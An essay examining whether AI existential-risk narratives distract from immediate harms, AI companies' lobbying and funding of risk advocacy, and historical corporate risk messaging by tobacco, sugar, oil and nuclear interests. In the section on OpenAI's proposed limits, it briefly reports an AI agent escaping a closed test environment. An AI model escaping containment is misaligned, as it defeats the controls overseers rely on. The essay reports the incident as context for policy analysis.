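In June 2023, a *Nature* editorial urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply, argues that the worse an outcome would be, the less evidence people should need before looking into it. Whether discussing one danger makes people neglect another is a separate question that researchers can test.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. The researchers recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, except for a control group that read nothing. The headlines were real, but the researchers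 had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not tone. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, or how much they would matter.

Headlines about existential risk from AI raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Their ratings for immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, although the 0.12 rise was not statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. The ratings for immediate harms should have fallen if catastrophe distracted people from them.

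One contrary result came from the May experiment, in which people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction (p = 0.051, against the usual cut-off of 0.05). The drop did not appear in the June experiment, which repeated the question with a larger sample. Throughout, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. Similarly, when Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans about AI in late 2025, job loss was the most common fear in every state.

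The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make readers forget about other problems. They are much weaker evidence about institutions, because a participant can rate two dangers as serious, while a legislative committee with time for one hearing has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws the same distinction and notes that the effects on political agendas, research funding and regulators' attention remain an open question. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI have made documented harms less visible.

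Luccioni and LaCroix claim that fear of catastrophe is "paralysing efforts" to deal with harms of this kind, but their own examples make this hard to believe. They report that opposition to data centres became one of the most bipartisan issues of the 2026 midterms, and that New York, San Francisco, the Canadian city of Hamilton and Thailand have all temporarily halted construction. People organised over electricity, water and land while extinction warnings were more prominent than ever.

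The philosophical paper *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions critics' claim that talk of extinction increased hype and investment, which then drew attention away from present harms. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused the investment, which made people worry more about catastrophe. Risto Uuk, one of the paper's authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk, though the argument doesn't depend on who makes it.

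Extinction may be a poor subject for a campaign. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them and existential risk had the least, in every demographic group. A campaigner could conclude that extinction warnings waste an opportunity, while a suspicious reader could conclude that a company afraid of regulation would be happy for its critics to talk about extinction. The results are consistent with both conclusions because the test measured people's responses, not anyone's motives.

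### Which companies supported which laws

If companies warned about catastrophe in order to get favourable rules, they should support the rules when somebody proposes them. Most have not.

| Proposal | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google and Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (2024), which required safety plans and outside audits for the most expensive models. The governor vetoed it. | Asked for changes, then judged that the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Opposed it | Opposed it |
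| A ten-year federal ban on state AI laws (2025). The Senate removed it from a larger bill. | Opposed the ban | Wanted federal rules to override state ones | Reportedly lobbied for the ban |
| California's SB 53 (2025), which requires published safety plans and incident reports. The governor signed it. | Endorsed it | Asked California to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead | Did not publicly endorse it |

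OpenAI, Google and Meta could all afford to comply with either California bill more easily than a start-up could, but none of them campaigned for either bill. This is strong evidence against a shared industry strategy of using fear to obtain regulation. Anthropic is the exception, as Sacks said. In its case, the contents of the law it endorsed matter more than its speeches.

SB 53 applies to models that take more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Most start-ups therefore have nothing to comply with. Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Amodei publicly rebutted Sacks's accusation a week later. The exemption for smaller companies was part of his answer. Luccioni and LaCroix name licensing, computing thresholds and costly compliance as ways to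 entrench large laboratories, but they add that much depends on how the rules are designed. A threshold like California's mostly protects small developers, at least until they grow large enough to compete with Anthropic.

Anthropic still benefited from SB 53. It already published the kind of safety plans the law requires, so the law placed little new burden on it, and competitors now had to publish such plans too. These ordinary commercial advantages would exist even if every safety argument for the rules were correct.

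Altman's call for licensing is a better example of a proposal that might have entrenched large companies. In May 2023 he asked the US Senate for an agency that would license the most powerful AI models, and licensing can protect the companies that already hold a licence. But two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous, so if the original proposal was meant to shut out competitors, OpenAI abandoned it.

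### Warnings before the companies

Scientists worried about losing control of machines long before AI companies existed. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the idea to a wide audience, including several people who went on to found AI companies.

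*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) collects evidence of AI executives' early views on AI risk. In October 2013, Amodei took part in a long debate about the risk from superintelligence, when he did not work in the technology industry and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he was already worried about an arms race and wanted AI organisations to cooperate. Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch.

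This rules out the theory that Amodei and Altman invented their fears to raise share prices. It doesn't rule out Serazio's theory, because an old, sincere belief can also become useful, and executives decide which beliefs to repeat, when, and to whom. Elon Musk gave critics good reason for suspicion in March 2023, when he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He had incorporated his own AI company, xAI, that same month.

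Alexander's other evidence concerns experts outside the companies. A 2024 survey by the research group AI Impacts covered 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics without company ties. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* describes an earlier round in more detail. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers in October 2023 and checked whether some groups were more likely than others to take part.

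Alexander concludes that unaffiliated experts are "just as concerned" as those at companies, but the 2024 figures he quotes combine both groups. The figures still show that worry is common in a mostly academic sample, which undermines Luccioni and LaCroix's claim that company leaders and investors are its main source. Neither survey is financially disinterested, since AI Impacts has received grants from funders who worry about AI risk. Alexander, a blogger, also helped write *AI 2027*. Company ties don't always make people more worried. Of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about AI and Yoshua Bengio warns about it from a university, while Yann LeCun runs an AI company and isn't worried.

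### Who pays for warnings

Anthropic's largest known political donation in this area is $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that wants stronger safeguards. The Texas Tribune notes that Anthropic itself reported the donation. Public First Action is a dark-money group, like Build American AI, so it may have other donors it hasn't named.

The group's stated priorities are to preserve states' power to regulate AI, protect whistleblowers, and make developers of advanced AI give the authorities advance notice of what they are doing. Two super PACs aligned with it supported candidates in Texas. Defending Our Values backed the Republicans Carlos De La Cruz (almost $480,000) and Alex Mealer (about $234,000), while Jobs and Democracy spent close to $150,000 on the Democrat Colin Allred. Allred and De La Cruz both favour strong controls on chip exports, which Anthropic also wants. Mealer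 called for uniform national rules, which seems closer to Leading the Future's position. Most AI super PAC advertisements in Texas did not mention AI, so a large part of this money probably did not pay for warnings about it.

Philanthropists fund far more of the warnings. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, and it has given hundreds of millions of dollars to research and advocacy on AI risk. It doesn't sell AI models, but it has ties to companies that do. In 2017 it gave OpenAI $30 million, and Holden Karnofsky, its director at the time, joined OpenAI's board. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic, where his wife, Daniela Amodei, is president. Moskovitz was also an early Anthropic investor.

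The Future of Life Institute began with other technology money. Musk gave it $10 million in 2015, and in 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave it tokens then worth about $665 million. Jaan Tallinn, one of the institute's founders, led Anthropic's first large investment round. His investment doesn't explain the institute's campaign to stop companies from building superintelligence, because stopping them would hurt Anthropic. Like Build American AI, the institute has paid online creators to make videos about AI. Viewers of either group's videos need to know who paid for them, and a label that names only an agency wouldn't tell them.

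Some of this philanthropy supports journalism. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays for reporters to work in established newsrooms. Its donors have included Coefficient Giving and the Future of Life Institute. It also publishes Transformer, which investigated Build American AI's list of "grassroots" supporters. Tarbell says its donors have no control over the reporting. OpenAI has made much the same promise about TBPN, although Tarbell's donors don't own the newsrooms where those reporters work. Transformer's figures came from public advertising records, so readers can check them independently.

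Fellowships reach officials more directly. Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which pays technology specialists to work in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics feared that these fellows would interest lawmakers in distant catastrophes and in licences that favour large companies. Congressional offices are short of technical staff, so a free adviser can be both useful and influential. The fellows' presence shows that the donors bought access to the discussion, but not that they changed a law, which would take evidence of what particular fellows wrote or advised.

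People who work for a nonprofit that exists to prevent an AI catastrophe also have a stake, because it would lose its donors if everyone decided the risk was negligible. That is a reason to check its claims, as it is with a company's, but most of its staff would gain nothing if AI models sold better.

### Amodei on public distrust

Amodei made his remarks about a crisis of trust in a long post on X on August 15, 2026, answering Baker's criticism. He traced distrust of companies and governments back decades and said the most accurate criticism of AI companies was that they "haven't yet delivered on our big promises". Ma reports that he also promised to be honest about risks in the meantime.

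Amodei's post can easily be read as a statement of principle. He rejected advice to sound more cheerful shortly before a share sale, when doing so might have been convenient, and he included his own company in the criticism. The post can also be read as a defence of his reputation, since an explanation based on decades of distrust makes his own warnings look unimportant. He offered no data to separate the effect of that distrust from the effect of his warnings.

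The warnings can also be read commercially, and Amodei partly supplied that reading. He called honesty right in itself, then added that for public trust it "may in fact be better than" ignoring risks. If he is correct, frank warnings help Anthropic stand out in an industry that people distrust. The remark doesn't make him insincere, but he would have reason to give the same warnings out of sincerity or commercial interest, so we can't infer his motive from the warnings themselves.

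Amodei said that Anthropic favours rules that slow down the leading companies and give smaller competitors an advantage, and he supported a regulator modelled on FINRA. FINRA is a private body that oversees American stockbrokers, is funded by their fees, and is supervised by a government agency. An AI version could hire experts faster than a government department, but it could also depend on the companies it was supposed to restrain. Who appoints its board and whether it could stop Anthropic from releasing a model would be better evidence about regulatory capture than the tone of Amodei's post.

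### OpenAI's proposal for limits

On November 30, 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. The two men wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future.

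OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed a week earlier as a shared metric for the industry (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. A score of 4 means the model is as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words. But a company could keep its score constant and still use later training to make a model much better at acting on its own, so a limit on perplexity alone might not restrain the abilities that people fear.

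OpenAI can point to one sacrifice as evidence of its sincerity. In September, after one of its AI agents got out of a closed test environment, the company paused training and testing of its strongest models, which it says came "at a real competitive cost". Shared limits would also solve a real problem, since a company that slows down alone may only fall behind.

But the same limits would protect OpenAI from competitors that didn't pause, and the statement does not call for a stop. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents human control as both a reason to limit AI and "the reason to keep building" it. An earlier post by Altman and Pachocki was similar. The Decoder found it awkward that OpenAI wanted the power to slow development when needed while planning to build an automated AI researcher and give everyone "a personal AGI".

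Brockman's donations to Leading the Future make the proposal harder to interpret. Fortune reported that Nathan Calvin of Encode AI had raised this conflict in April, when OpenAI published its earlier policy ideas. Brockman could consistently want international limits and dislike having a different law in every state. He could also prefer an international agreement because it would take effect later than a state law. The statement doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to one that didn't. OpenAI could make the charitable reading much more convincing by naming a first limit that its next model might exceed and letting someone outside the company decide whether it had.

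## What did tobacco, sugar, oil and nuclear companies do to shape beliefs about risk?

Outsiders can rarely check a company's public statements about risk against its private ones, but lawsuits, leaks and university archives have opened some of the files of tobacco, sugar and oil companies. A false public statement may be an honest mistake, but it is evidence of deception if the people who made it had good reason at the time to believe the opposite. It is therefore important to establish when they learned of the risk and when they made the statement.

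### The Frank Statement and the private files

By the end of 1953, several studies of patients had linked smoking with lung cancer, and researchers had produced tumours on mice by painting their skin with cigarette tar. The heads of the biggest American cigarette companies met the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton at the Plaza Hotel in New York to plan a response. The result was a research committee that Hill & Knowlton ran from one floor below its own offices in the Empire State Building, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*.

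On January 4, 1954, the committee ran a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in more than 400 newspapers. *Jan. 4, 1954 : TIRC Announced*, a page in the tobacco archive, reproduces the text and gives the intended audience as 43 million Americans. The sponsors, 14 tobacco companies and trade associations, told readers that there was "no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes" of lung cancer. They also said they believed cigarettes were "not injurious to health", and promised to pay for research under a scientist of "unimpeachable integrity".

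Some of this was defensible in 1954, when doctors still disagreed about the evidence, but the statement of belief is harder to defend. In 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R. J. Reynolds, reviewed the published research for the company and concluded that it tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. One chemist's review can't establish what 14 sponsors believed, but broader private evidence soon followed. In 1958 three scientists from the British tobacco industry toured American laboratories and reported that all but one of the people they met thought smoking caused lung cancer.

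On July 17, 1963, Addison Yeaman, the top lawyer at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, wrote a memo assessing how much damage the Surgeon General's coming report on smoking could do. PBS's *Addison Yeaman Memo* treats the memo as proof that senior executives knew about the dangers of smoking by then. Yeaman also wrote that nicotine was addictive. In April 1994, the heads of seven tobacco companies, including Brown & Williamson, told a congressional committee under oath that they believed it was not.

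The tobacco industry's most famous document is a 1969 proposal from Brown & Williamson for adding editorial text to cigarette advertisements. Its author, whose identity is uncertain, wrote, "Doubt is our product", because doubt was the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind. SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* records a later passage that people usually leave out, in which the author argued that a public controversy would let the company "put across the real facts about smoking and health". The memo proves that someone at the company wanted to create a controversy, but not that the author thought cigarettes were deadly or that the company adopted the plan.

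In a May 1972 memo, Fred Panzer, a public relations specialist at the tobacco industry's lobby group, the Tobacco Institute, told the institute's president that the industry had followed a single strategy for nearly 20 years. Part of that strategy was "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it", according to an extract from the US government's racketeering case that SourceWatch published. Panzer was describing the past to his own boss, so he had little reason to exaggerate the industry's dishonesty.

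The promised research took place, and some of it was good science. But *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) describes industry lawyers helping to select projects, and a lawyer preparing for lawsuits has a reason to avoid studies that might help the other side. *Blowing Smoke*, from the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society, argues more broadly that money for endless research helped universities and health organisations put off action.

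Tobacco companies also blamed smokers. Early lawsuits against the companies mostly failed because jurors held smokers responsible for their own habit. In Medical Xpress' *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says* (2007), the Stanford historian Robert Proctor summarised the industry's later defence as "everyone knew but no one had proof". This defence was awkward because the companies had spent decades telling the same smokers that the danger was in doubt.

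### Cigarettes in films

Tobacco companies paid for exposure in films as well as newspapers. In a 1983 letter, Sylvester Stallone agreed to use Brown & Williamson products in at least five films for $500,000, though the letter doesn't show whether he did so. Philip Morris paid $350,000 for its Lark cigarettes to appear in the James Bond film *Licence to Kill* (1989).

Product placement in films has an advantage over an advertisement like the Frank Statement, because a film star who lights a cigarette makes no claim about its safety that a scientist could dispute. This does not establish how much smoking in films influences viewers.

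### How the archive opened, and the 2006 judgment

Merrell Williams, who worked for a law firm representing Brown & Williamson, took thousands of pages of the tobacco company's documents. An anonymous sender calling himself "Mr. Butts" mailed a set to Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco. Glantz and his colleagues analysed these documents, along with others from Congress and a former officer of British American Tobacco, in a series of medical papers. *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995) introduced the series.

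Leaked papers are a biased sample, since someone who steals documents will probably take the most damaging ones. Lawsuits by American states reduced this problem by forcing tobacco companies to hand over millions of pages, dull ones as well as damaging ones. A 1998 settlement with 46 states then banned payments for placing cigarettes in films, closed the industry's research council, and required the companies to put the documents online. The UCSF Industry Documents Library says its tobacco archive holds 14 million documents. The archive is still incomplete, because the companies withheld some papers as confidential legal advice.

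The US government used many of these documents in *United States v. Philip Morris*, a civil case it brought in 1999 under a racketeering law designed for organised crime. After a nine-month trial, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in 2006 that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public about the diseases smoking causes, the addictiveness of nicotine, "light" cigarettes, second-hand smoke and their marketing to young people. An appeals court upheld most of the ruling in 2009.

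The government had wanted $280 billion of the tobacco companies' past profits, but the appeals court had already decided that the law didn't allow it. Judge Kessler instead ordered the companies to publish corrective statements. After years of argument over the wording, these began to appear in newspapers and on television in November 2017. Kessler's findings are stronger evidence than any single memo, because the companies' lawyers could explain each document and question the government's witnesses.

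### The sugar industry's Harvard review

The Sugar Research Foundation, a trade body, was funding science a decade before the Frank Statement. Its first scientific director, Robert Hockett, moved to the tobacco industry's committee in 1954, so tobacco companies may have learned from sugar companies how to sponsor research.

In July 1965, a New York newspaper reported new studies that linked sugar with heart disease. Within days, the Sugar Research Foundation approved a review of the evidence, for which it paid three Harvard nutrition scientists, Robert McGandy, Mark Hegsted and Fredrick Stare, $6,500 (about $50,000 in 2016 money). Cristin Kearns, Laura Schmidt and Stanton Glantz reconstructed what happened next from letters in university archives and published their account in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2016.

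John Hickson, who ran the foundation's research, told Hegsted that he was particularly interested in the claims against sugar and sent him articles to cover. Hegsted replied that the team was "well aware" of this interest. He later blamed a delay on having to "rework a section in rebuttal" whenever a group in Iowa published new evidence against sugar. After reading a draft, Hickson assured him it was "quite what we had in mind".

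The two-part review, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1967, concluded that the only changes in diet needed to prevent heart disease were to eat less cholesterol and to replace some saturated fat with polyunsaturated fat. Kearns and her colleagues argued that the reviewers had rejected studies of sugar for weaknesses that they tolerated in studies of fat. The review named other sources of funding but left out the foundation. The journal didn't require authors to disclose conflicts of interest until 1984. The Sugar Association defended the foundation partly on this ground in 2016, but accepted that the foundation should have been more open.

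### How much did the review matter?

CUNY SPH's *Researchers challenge claims that sugar industry shifted blame to fat* (2018) summarises a *Science* article by the historians David Merritt Johns and Gerald Oppenheimer, who found "no 'smoking gun'". They argued that extensive research had already led many leading scientists to consider dietary fat a likely cause of heart disease by the 1960s. Hegsted was one of them. Reason Foundation's *The Reality Behind the ‘Big Sugar’ Conspiracy Theory* notes that he published a well-known paper on fat and blood cholesterol in 1965, two years before the sponsored review appeared.

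*The sugar industry's efforts to manipulate research on fluoride effectiveness and toxicity*, a later history, dates the start of the industry's influence two decades earlier. It reports that the industry had quietly funded Stare since 1944 and had also funded Ancel Keys, the best-known advocate of the theory that fat causes heart disease. If so, the scientific agreement that Johns and Oppenheimer describe was not entirely independent of the industry's money. But Keys had evidence of his own, and nobody has shown that the grants changed his conclusions. Health authorities still advise people to limit saturated fat.

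The letters prove that the foundation hired sympathetic experts, told them what it cared about and hid its role, but not that it changed the experts' minds or American nutrition policy. In 1965 the foundation was reacting to new and disputed evidence, so it did not know that sugar caused heart disease in the way that tobacco executives knew that smoking caused cancer.

The foundation's handling of later evidence looks worse. *Sugar industry sponsorship of germ-free rodent studies linking sucrose to hyperlipidemia* describes rat research that the foundation funded at the University of Birmingham in England. Early results suggested that gut bacteria helped sugar raise blood fat levels, and that sugar might be linked to bladder cancer. The foundation stopped funding the work in 1970, shortly before it was due to finish, and the results were never published. The findings were preliminary and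 came from rats, so publication might not have changed anyone's diet. Still, a sponsor that publishes only favourable results gives the public a distorted account of the evidence.

Tooth decay is the clearest case of the sugar industry privately accepting that its product did harm. By 1950 the foundation was looking for ways to control decay without people eating less sugar. In 2010 Kearns found 319 documents in the files of Roger Adams, a chemist who had advised the foundation. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* uses them to study a US government programme against tooth decay that began in 1971. The industry helped choose the programme's research questions, so it didn't have to dispute any findings about sugar. It had suggested research on vaccines and on enzymes that break up dental plaque, and 78% of its submission reappeared in the government's call for proposals.

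The sugar industry then turned to public relations. In 1975 the Sugar Association issued *Sugar in the Diet of Man*, a set of supposedly independent scientific reviews, and used it in a campaign that won a public relations award in 1976. *In defense of sugar* traces the preparations to a 1971 report by the agency Ruder and Finn. Stare was again one of the scientists who helped the industry, and by then he was on the advisory council of Amstar, the largest sugar manufacturer.

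### What Exxon and Mobil told different audiences

The evidence about oil companies is more quantitative. *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)* (Supran and Oreskes, 2017) compared 187 documents from Exxon, Mobil and ExxonMobil, which the two companies formed by merging in 1999. The 36 most public were "advertorials", paid opinion pieces that ran next to the comment articles in the *New York Times*.

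The researchers recorded each document's position on whether climate change was real and caused by people, whether it was serious, and whether it could be solved. For the first question, they marked passages that acknowledged human-caused warming and passages that doubted it, then gave the whole document a position. In 1990 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, first concluded that the world was warming, and in 1995 that people were responsible, so the researchers excused earlier doubts about each point as reasonable at the time.

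In a 1982 briefing, Exxon staff wrote that there was "no unambiguous scientific evidence that the earth is warming", which the researchers counted as reasonable doubt. In a 1997 advertorial, Mobil told readers that "we still don't know what role man-made greenhouse gases might play". The researchers counted this as unreasonable doubt because the IPCC had found a human influence two years earlier.

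One researcher coded all the documents, and the other independently coded a random 36. They agreed on the overall position in 89% of those 36. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when coders agree perfectly, was 0.85.

| Type of document | Total | Took a position on human-caused warming | Acknowledged it without unreasonable doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed papers | 72 | 47 | 39 (83%) |
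| Internal documents | 32 | 20 | 16 (80%) |
| Other publications, such as reports and speeches | 47 | 35 | 23 (66%) |
| Advertorials | 36 | 26 | 3 (12%) |

Of the 26 advertorials that took a position, 21 (81%) expressed only doubt. Some also misused evidence. In 2000 ExxonMobil printed a graph of past temperatures in the Sargasso Sea, part of the Atlantic, under the title "Unsettled Science". Lloyd Keigwin, the scientist whose data it used, called this "very misleading" because the graph did not show temperatures for the whole planet.

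The rule for reasonable doubt affects the internal figure more than the others. It was meant to favor the company, but it also widens the gap in the table, because an early memo that accepted the theory and stressed the uncertainties now counts as a plain acknowledgement. Without the rule, only 17% of the internal documents with a position acknowledged human-caused warming without also doubting it, while 61% did both. In total, 78% still acknowledged it, compared with 19% of the advertorials, so the contrast doesn't depend on the rule.

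Timing also weakens the comparison between the internal documents and the advertorials. All but two of the documents date from before 1990, while nine of the advertorials that expressed doubt appeared in 1997 alone. The peer-reviewed papers are a fairer comparison, because the company's scientists published them in the same years as the advertorials that contradicted them.

### ExxonMobil's reply and the researchers' answer

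Before the study, ExxonMobil said it had researched climate change openly for decades and invited the public to read its documents. It then accused the researchers of claiming that it had suppressed its science. The researchers called this a straw man in *Yes, ExxonMobil misled the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2017), because their study had praised the company's scientific publications and objected to its advertising.

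Vijay Swarup, an ExxonMobil vice president, gave the company's formal response in *Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’* (2020). According to Inside Climate News' *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research* (2020), his main criticisms were that the study compared Mobil's advertorials with Exxon's internal papers, although the two were separate companies until 1999; that it examined only a small share of the advertorials, from a collection Greenpeace had compiled; and that an expert review had found fault with its methods.

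In response to criticism of their sample, Supran and Oreskes searched newspaper archives and checked 1,448 advertisements, most of them unrelated to climate change, for *Addendum to ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’* (2020). For the years of the original study, they found 39 advertorials that took a position, of which 28 (72%) expressed doubt, compared with 81% in the original sample. Over all years from 1972 to 2009, the share was 51%, because later advertorials more often accepted the problem, usually by discussing ways to cut emissions. The larger sample weakened the result somewhat but didn't reverse it.

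Swarup was right that Mobil's advertisements can't prove that Exxon was inconsistent. But *Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'* (Supran and Oreskes, 2020) presents a 1983 Mobil report that shows what Mobil knew. According to the report, burning fossil fuels could warm the planet by 3 to 6°F (1.7 to 3.3°C) if carbon dioxide doubled, though the estimate was considerably uncertain. The report also warned that public concern could lead to restrictions on fossil fuels. ExxonMobil continued to publish doubts after the merger, when it was responsible for both companies' knowledge. There is still less evidence about Mobil before 1999 than about Exxon.

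ExxonMobil had hired the expert behind the review, Kimberly Neuendorf of Cleveland State University, to help it fight lawsuits, and Swarup didn't mention the payment. The 2017 study has ties to ExxonMobil's opponents. The Rockefeller Family Fund, a charity that has campaigned against the company, helped pay for the study, and both researchers have given expert input in climate lawsuits. They disclosed these ties and published the quotations behind their coding so that critics can check it.

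### The company's climate projections

*Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compared 16 projections of global temperature from the company's files with the warming that followed. The projections appeared in 12 documents from 1977 to 2003. Company scientists had built or run the models for 12 of the 16 projections, often with outside researchers.

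A projection can fail because the climate model is wrong or because its users guessed wrongly about future emissions. The researchers therefore used two tests. The first compared projected and actual warming over time, and the second compared warming for a given amount of "forcing", the extra energy that people's emissions trap:

*implied response = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing)*

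Doubling carbon dioxide produces a forcing of 3.7 watts per square metre, so the result is the warming that each model implied for a doubling. A model that projected 0.5°C of warming from 1 watt per square metre of extra forcing would have an implied response of 1.85°C, whatever its users had assumed about oil consumption.

Between 63% and 83% of the company's projections were consistent with later observations, depending on the test. They projected an average of 0.20°C of warming per decade, about the same as academic and government models. Company scientists also correctly predicted that human-caused warming would become detectable around 2000, give or take five years.

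The accuracy of Exxon's projections shows that the company had as good a basis for judgement as independent scientists did. That makes the advertorials hard to excuse as ignorance, especially when they dismissed climate models as unreliable. The accuracy doesn't prove that executives were certain, because nobody at Exxon in 1982 could have known that the projections would turn out so well.

Oil companies also used an industry group, the Global Climate Coalition, which publicly questioned the case for cutting emissions. In 1995 Mobil helped write an internal primer for the coalition's members that rejected the arguments of climate "contrarians" as unconvincing. Later messages moved away from open doubt. *Rhetoric and frame analysis of ExxonMobil's climate change communications* (Supran and Oreskes, 2021) found that ExxonMobil talked about climate "risk" and consumers' "demand" for energy.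 "Demand" makes customers sound responsible for emissions and the company sound like a supplier meeting their needs.

American courts have not tested the evidence against oil companies as thoroughly as Kessler tested the evidence against tobacco. ExxonMobil won a 2019 trial in New York, but that case concerned what it had told investors about the cost of future climate rules. On October 5, 2026, the US Supreme Court heard Boulder, Colorado's case against ExxonMobil and Suncor. The ruling could decide whether more than two dozen similar claims go ahead (Kusnetz, 2026, *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies*). The companies argue that federal law overrides Boulder's claims (Drugmand, 2026, *Climate Deception Suit Comes To The Supreme Court*), and the Court could rule on that argument without deciding whether anyone deceived the public.

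### General Motors' Futurama

Some companies have sponsored visions of the future without having to deny that their products do harm. At the New York World's Fair in 1939, General Motors carried millions of visitors in moving armchairs over Futurama, a model of the United States in 1960 with about half a million miniature buildings. It showed wide motorways on which radio signals would keep fast cars a safe distance apart. Visitors left with a badge that read "I Have Seen the Future". Futurama's designer, Norman Bel Geddes, had made a similar model city for a Shell advertisement two years earlier.

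GM's name was on the building, so visitors could see who had paid for it, but they may not have noticed that the future on display would cost taxpayers a great deal. The columnist Walter Lippmann remarked that GM had spent a small fortune persuading Americans to rebuild their cities and highways with public money so that they could fully enjoy its private products.

About 30,000 Americans a year were dying in traffic at the time. GM didn't dispute this, and Futurama presented better roads as the answer. That was partly right, since motorways are safer per mile than ordinary roads, but Futurama also directed attention away from slower cars and better public transport. In the 1920s, car companies and motoring clubs had popularised the word "jaywalker", which put the blame for accidents on people crossing the street. Government engineers were already planning a national road network in 1939,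 so GM was not solely responsible for what followed.

### Our Friend the Atom

Disney's *Our Friend the Atom* aired on American television in January 1957, just over three years after President Eisenhower launched a campaign for peaceful nuclear technology. The film historian Mark Langer has traced how the government's information agency, the US Navy and General Dynamics supported the project. General Dynamics had built the Navy's first nuclear submarine and hoped to sell reactors.

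The presenter, the physicist Heinz Haber, compares the atom to a genie in a bottle. A fisherman lets the genie out, and it threatens to kill him. He tricks it back into the bottle and releases it only when it promises him three wishes, which in Haber's version are for energy, for food and health, and for peace. The film acknowledges the danger of nuclear weapons but reassures viewers by treating it as the first half of a story that ends with the genie under control.

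The risk of reactor accidents was also on the public record. In March 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, published an estimate that a very severe accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in damage. Companies were unwilling to build reactors if they might have to pay such sums, and Congress limited their liability that September.

The commission was less open when it updated the study in 1964 and 1965. The worst case rose to 45,000 deaths, and after consulting the nuclear industry, the commission decided not to publish the results, which stayed out of public view until 1973. Publishing only the death toll could also have misled people, because these were worst cases without reliable probabilities, but the commission could have explained that, as it had in 1957. Withholding the results was closer to what the tobacco and sugar industries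 did than anything in Disney's film was, though a government agency was mainly responsible.

### Techniques by industry

Most of these industries used several techniques at once. One technique was the front group, an organisation that looks independent but relies on an industry for money or direction. The table includes only examples with reasonably good evidence, so a dash doesn't mean an industry never used the technique.

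| Technique | Tobacco | Sugar | Oil | Cars and nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Manufacturing doubt** | The Frank Statement and the strategy that Panzer described | The Harvard review's double standard for studies of sugar | Mobil's and ExxonMobil's advertorials | — |
| **Funding research** | A research council, with lawyers helping to choose projects | The Harvard review, and a rat study that never appeared | Exxon's climate models, which were accurate | The unpublished accident study, which the government funded |
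| **Placing stories** | Payments for cigarettes in films | *Sugar in the Diet of Man*, for journalists and the public | Advertorials beside newspaper comment articles | Futurama and *Our Friend the Atom* |
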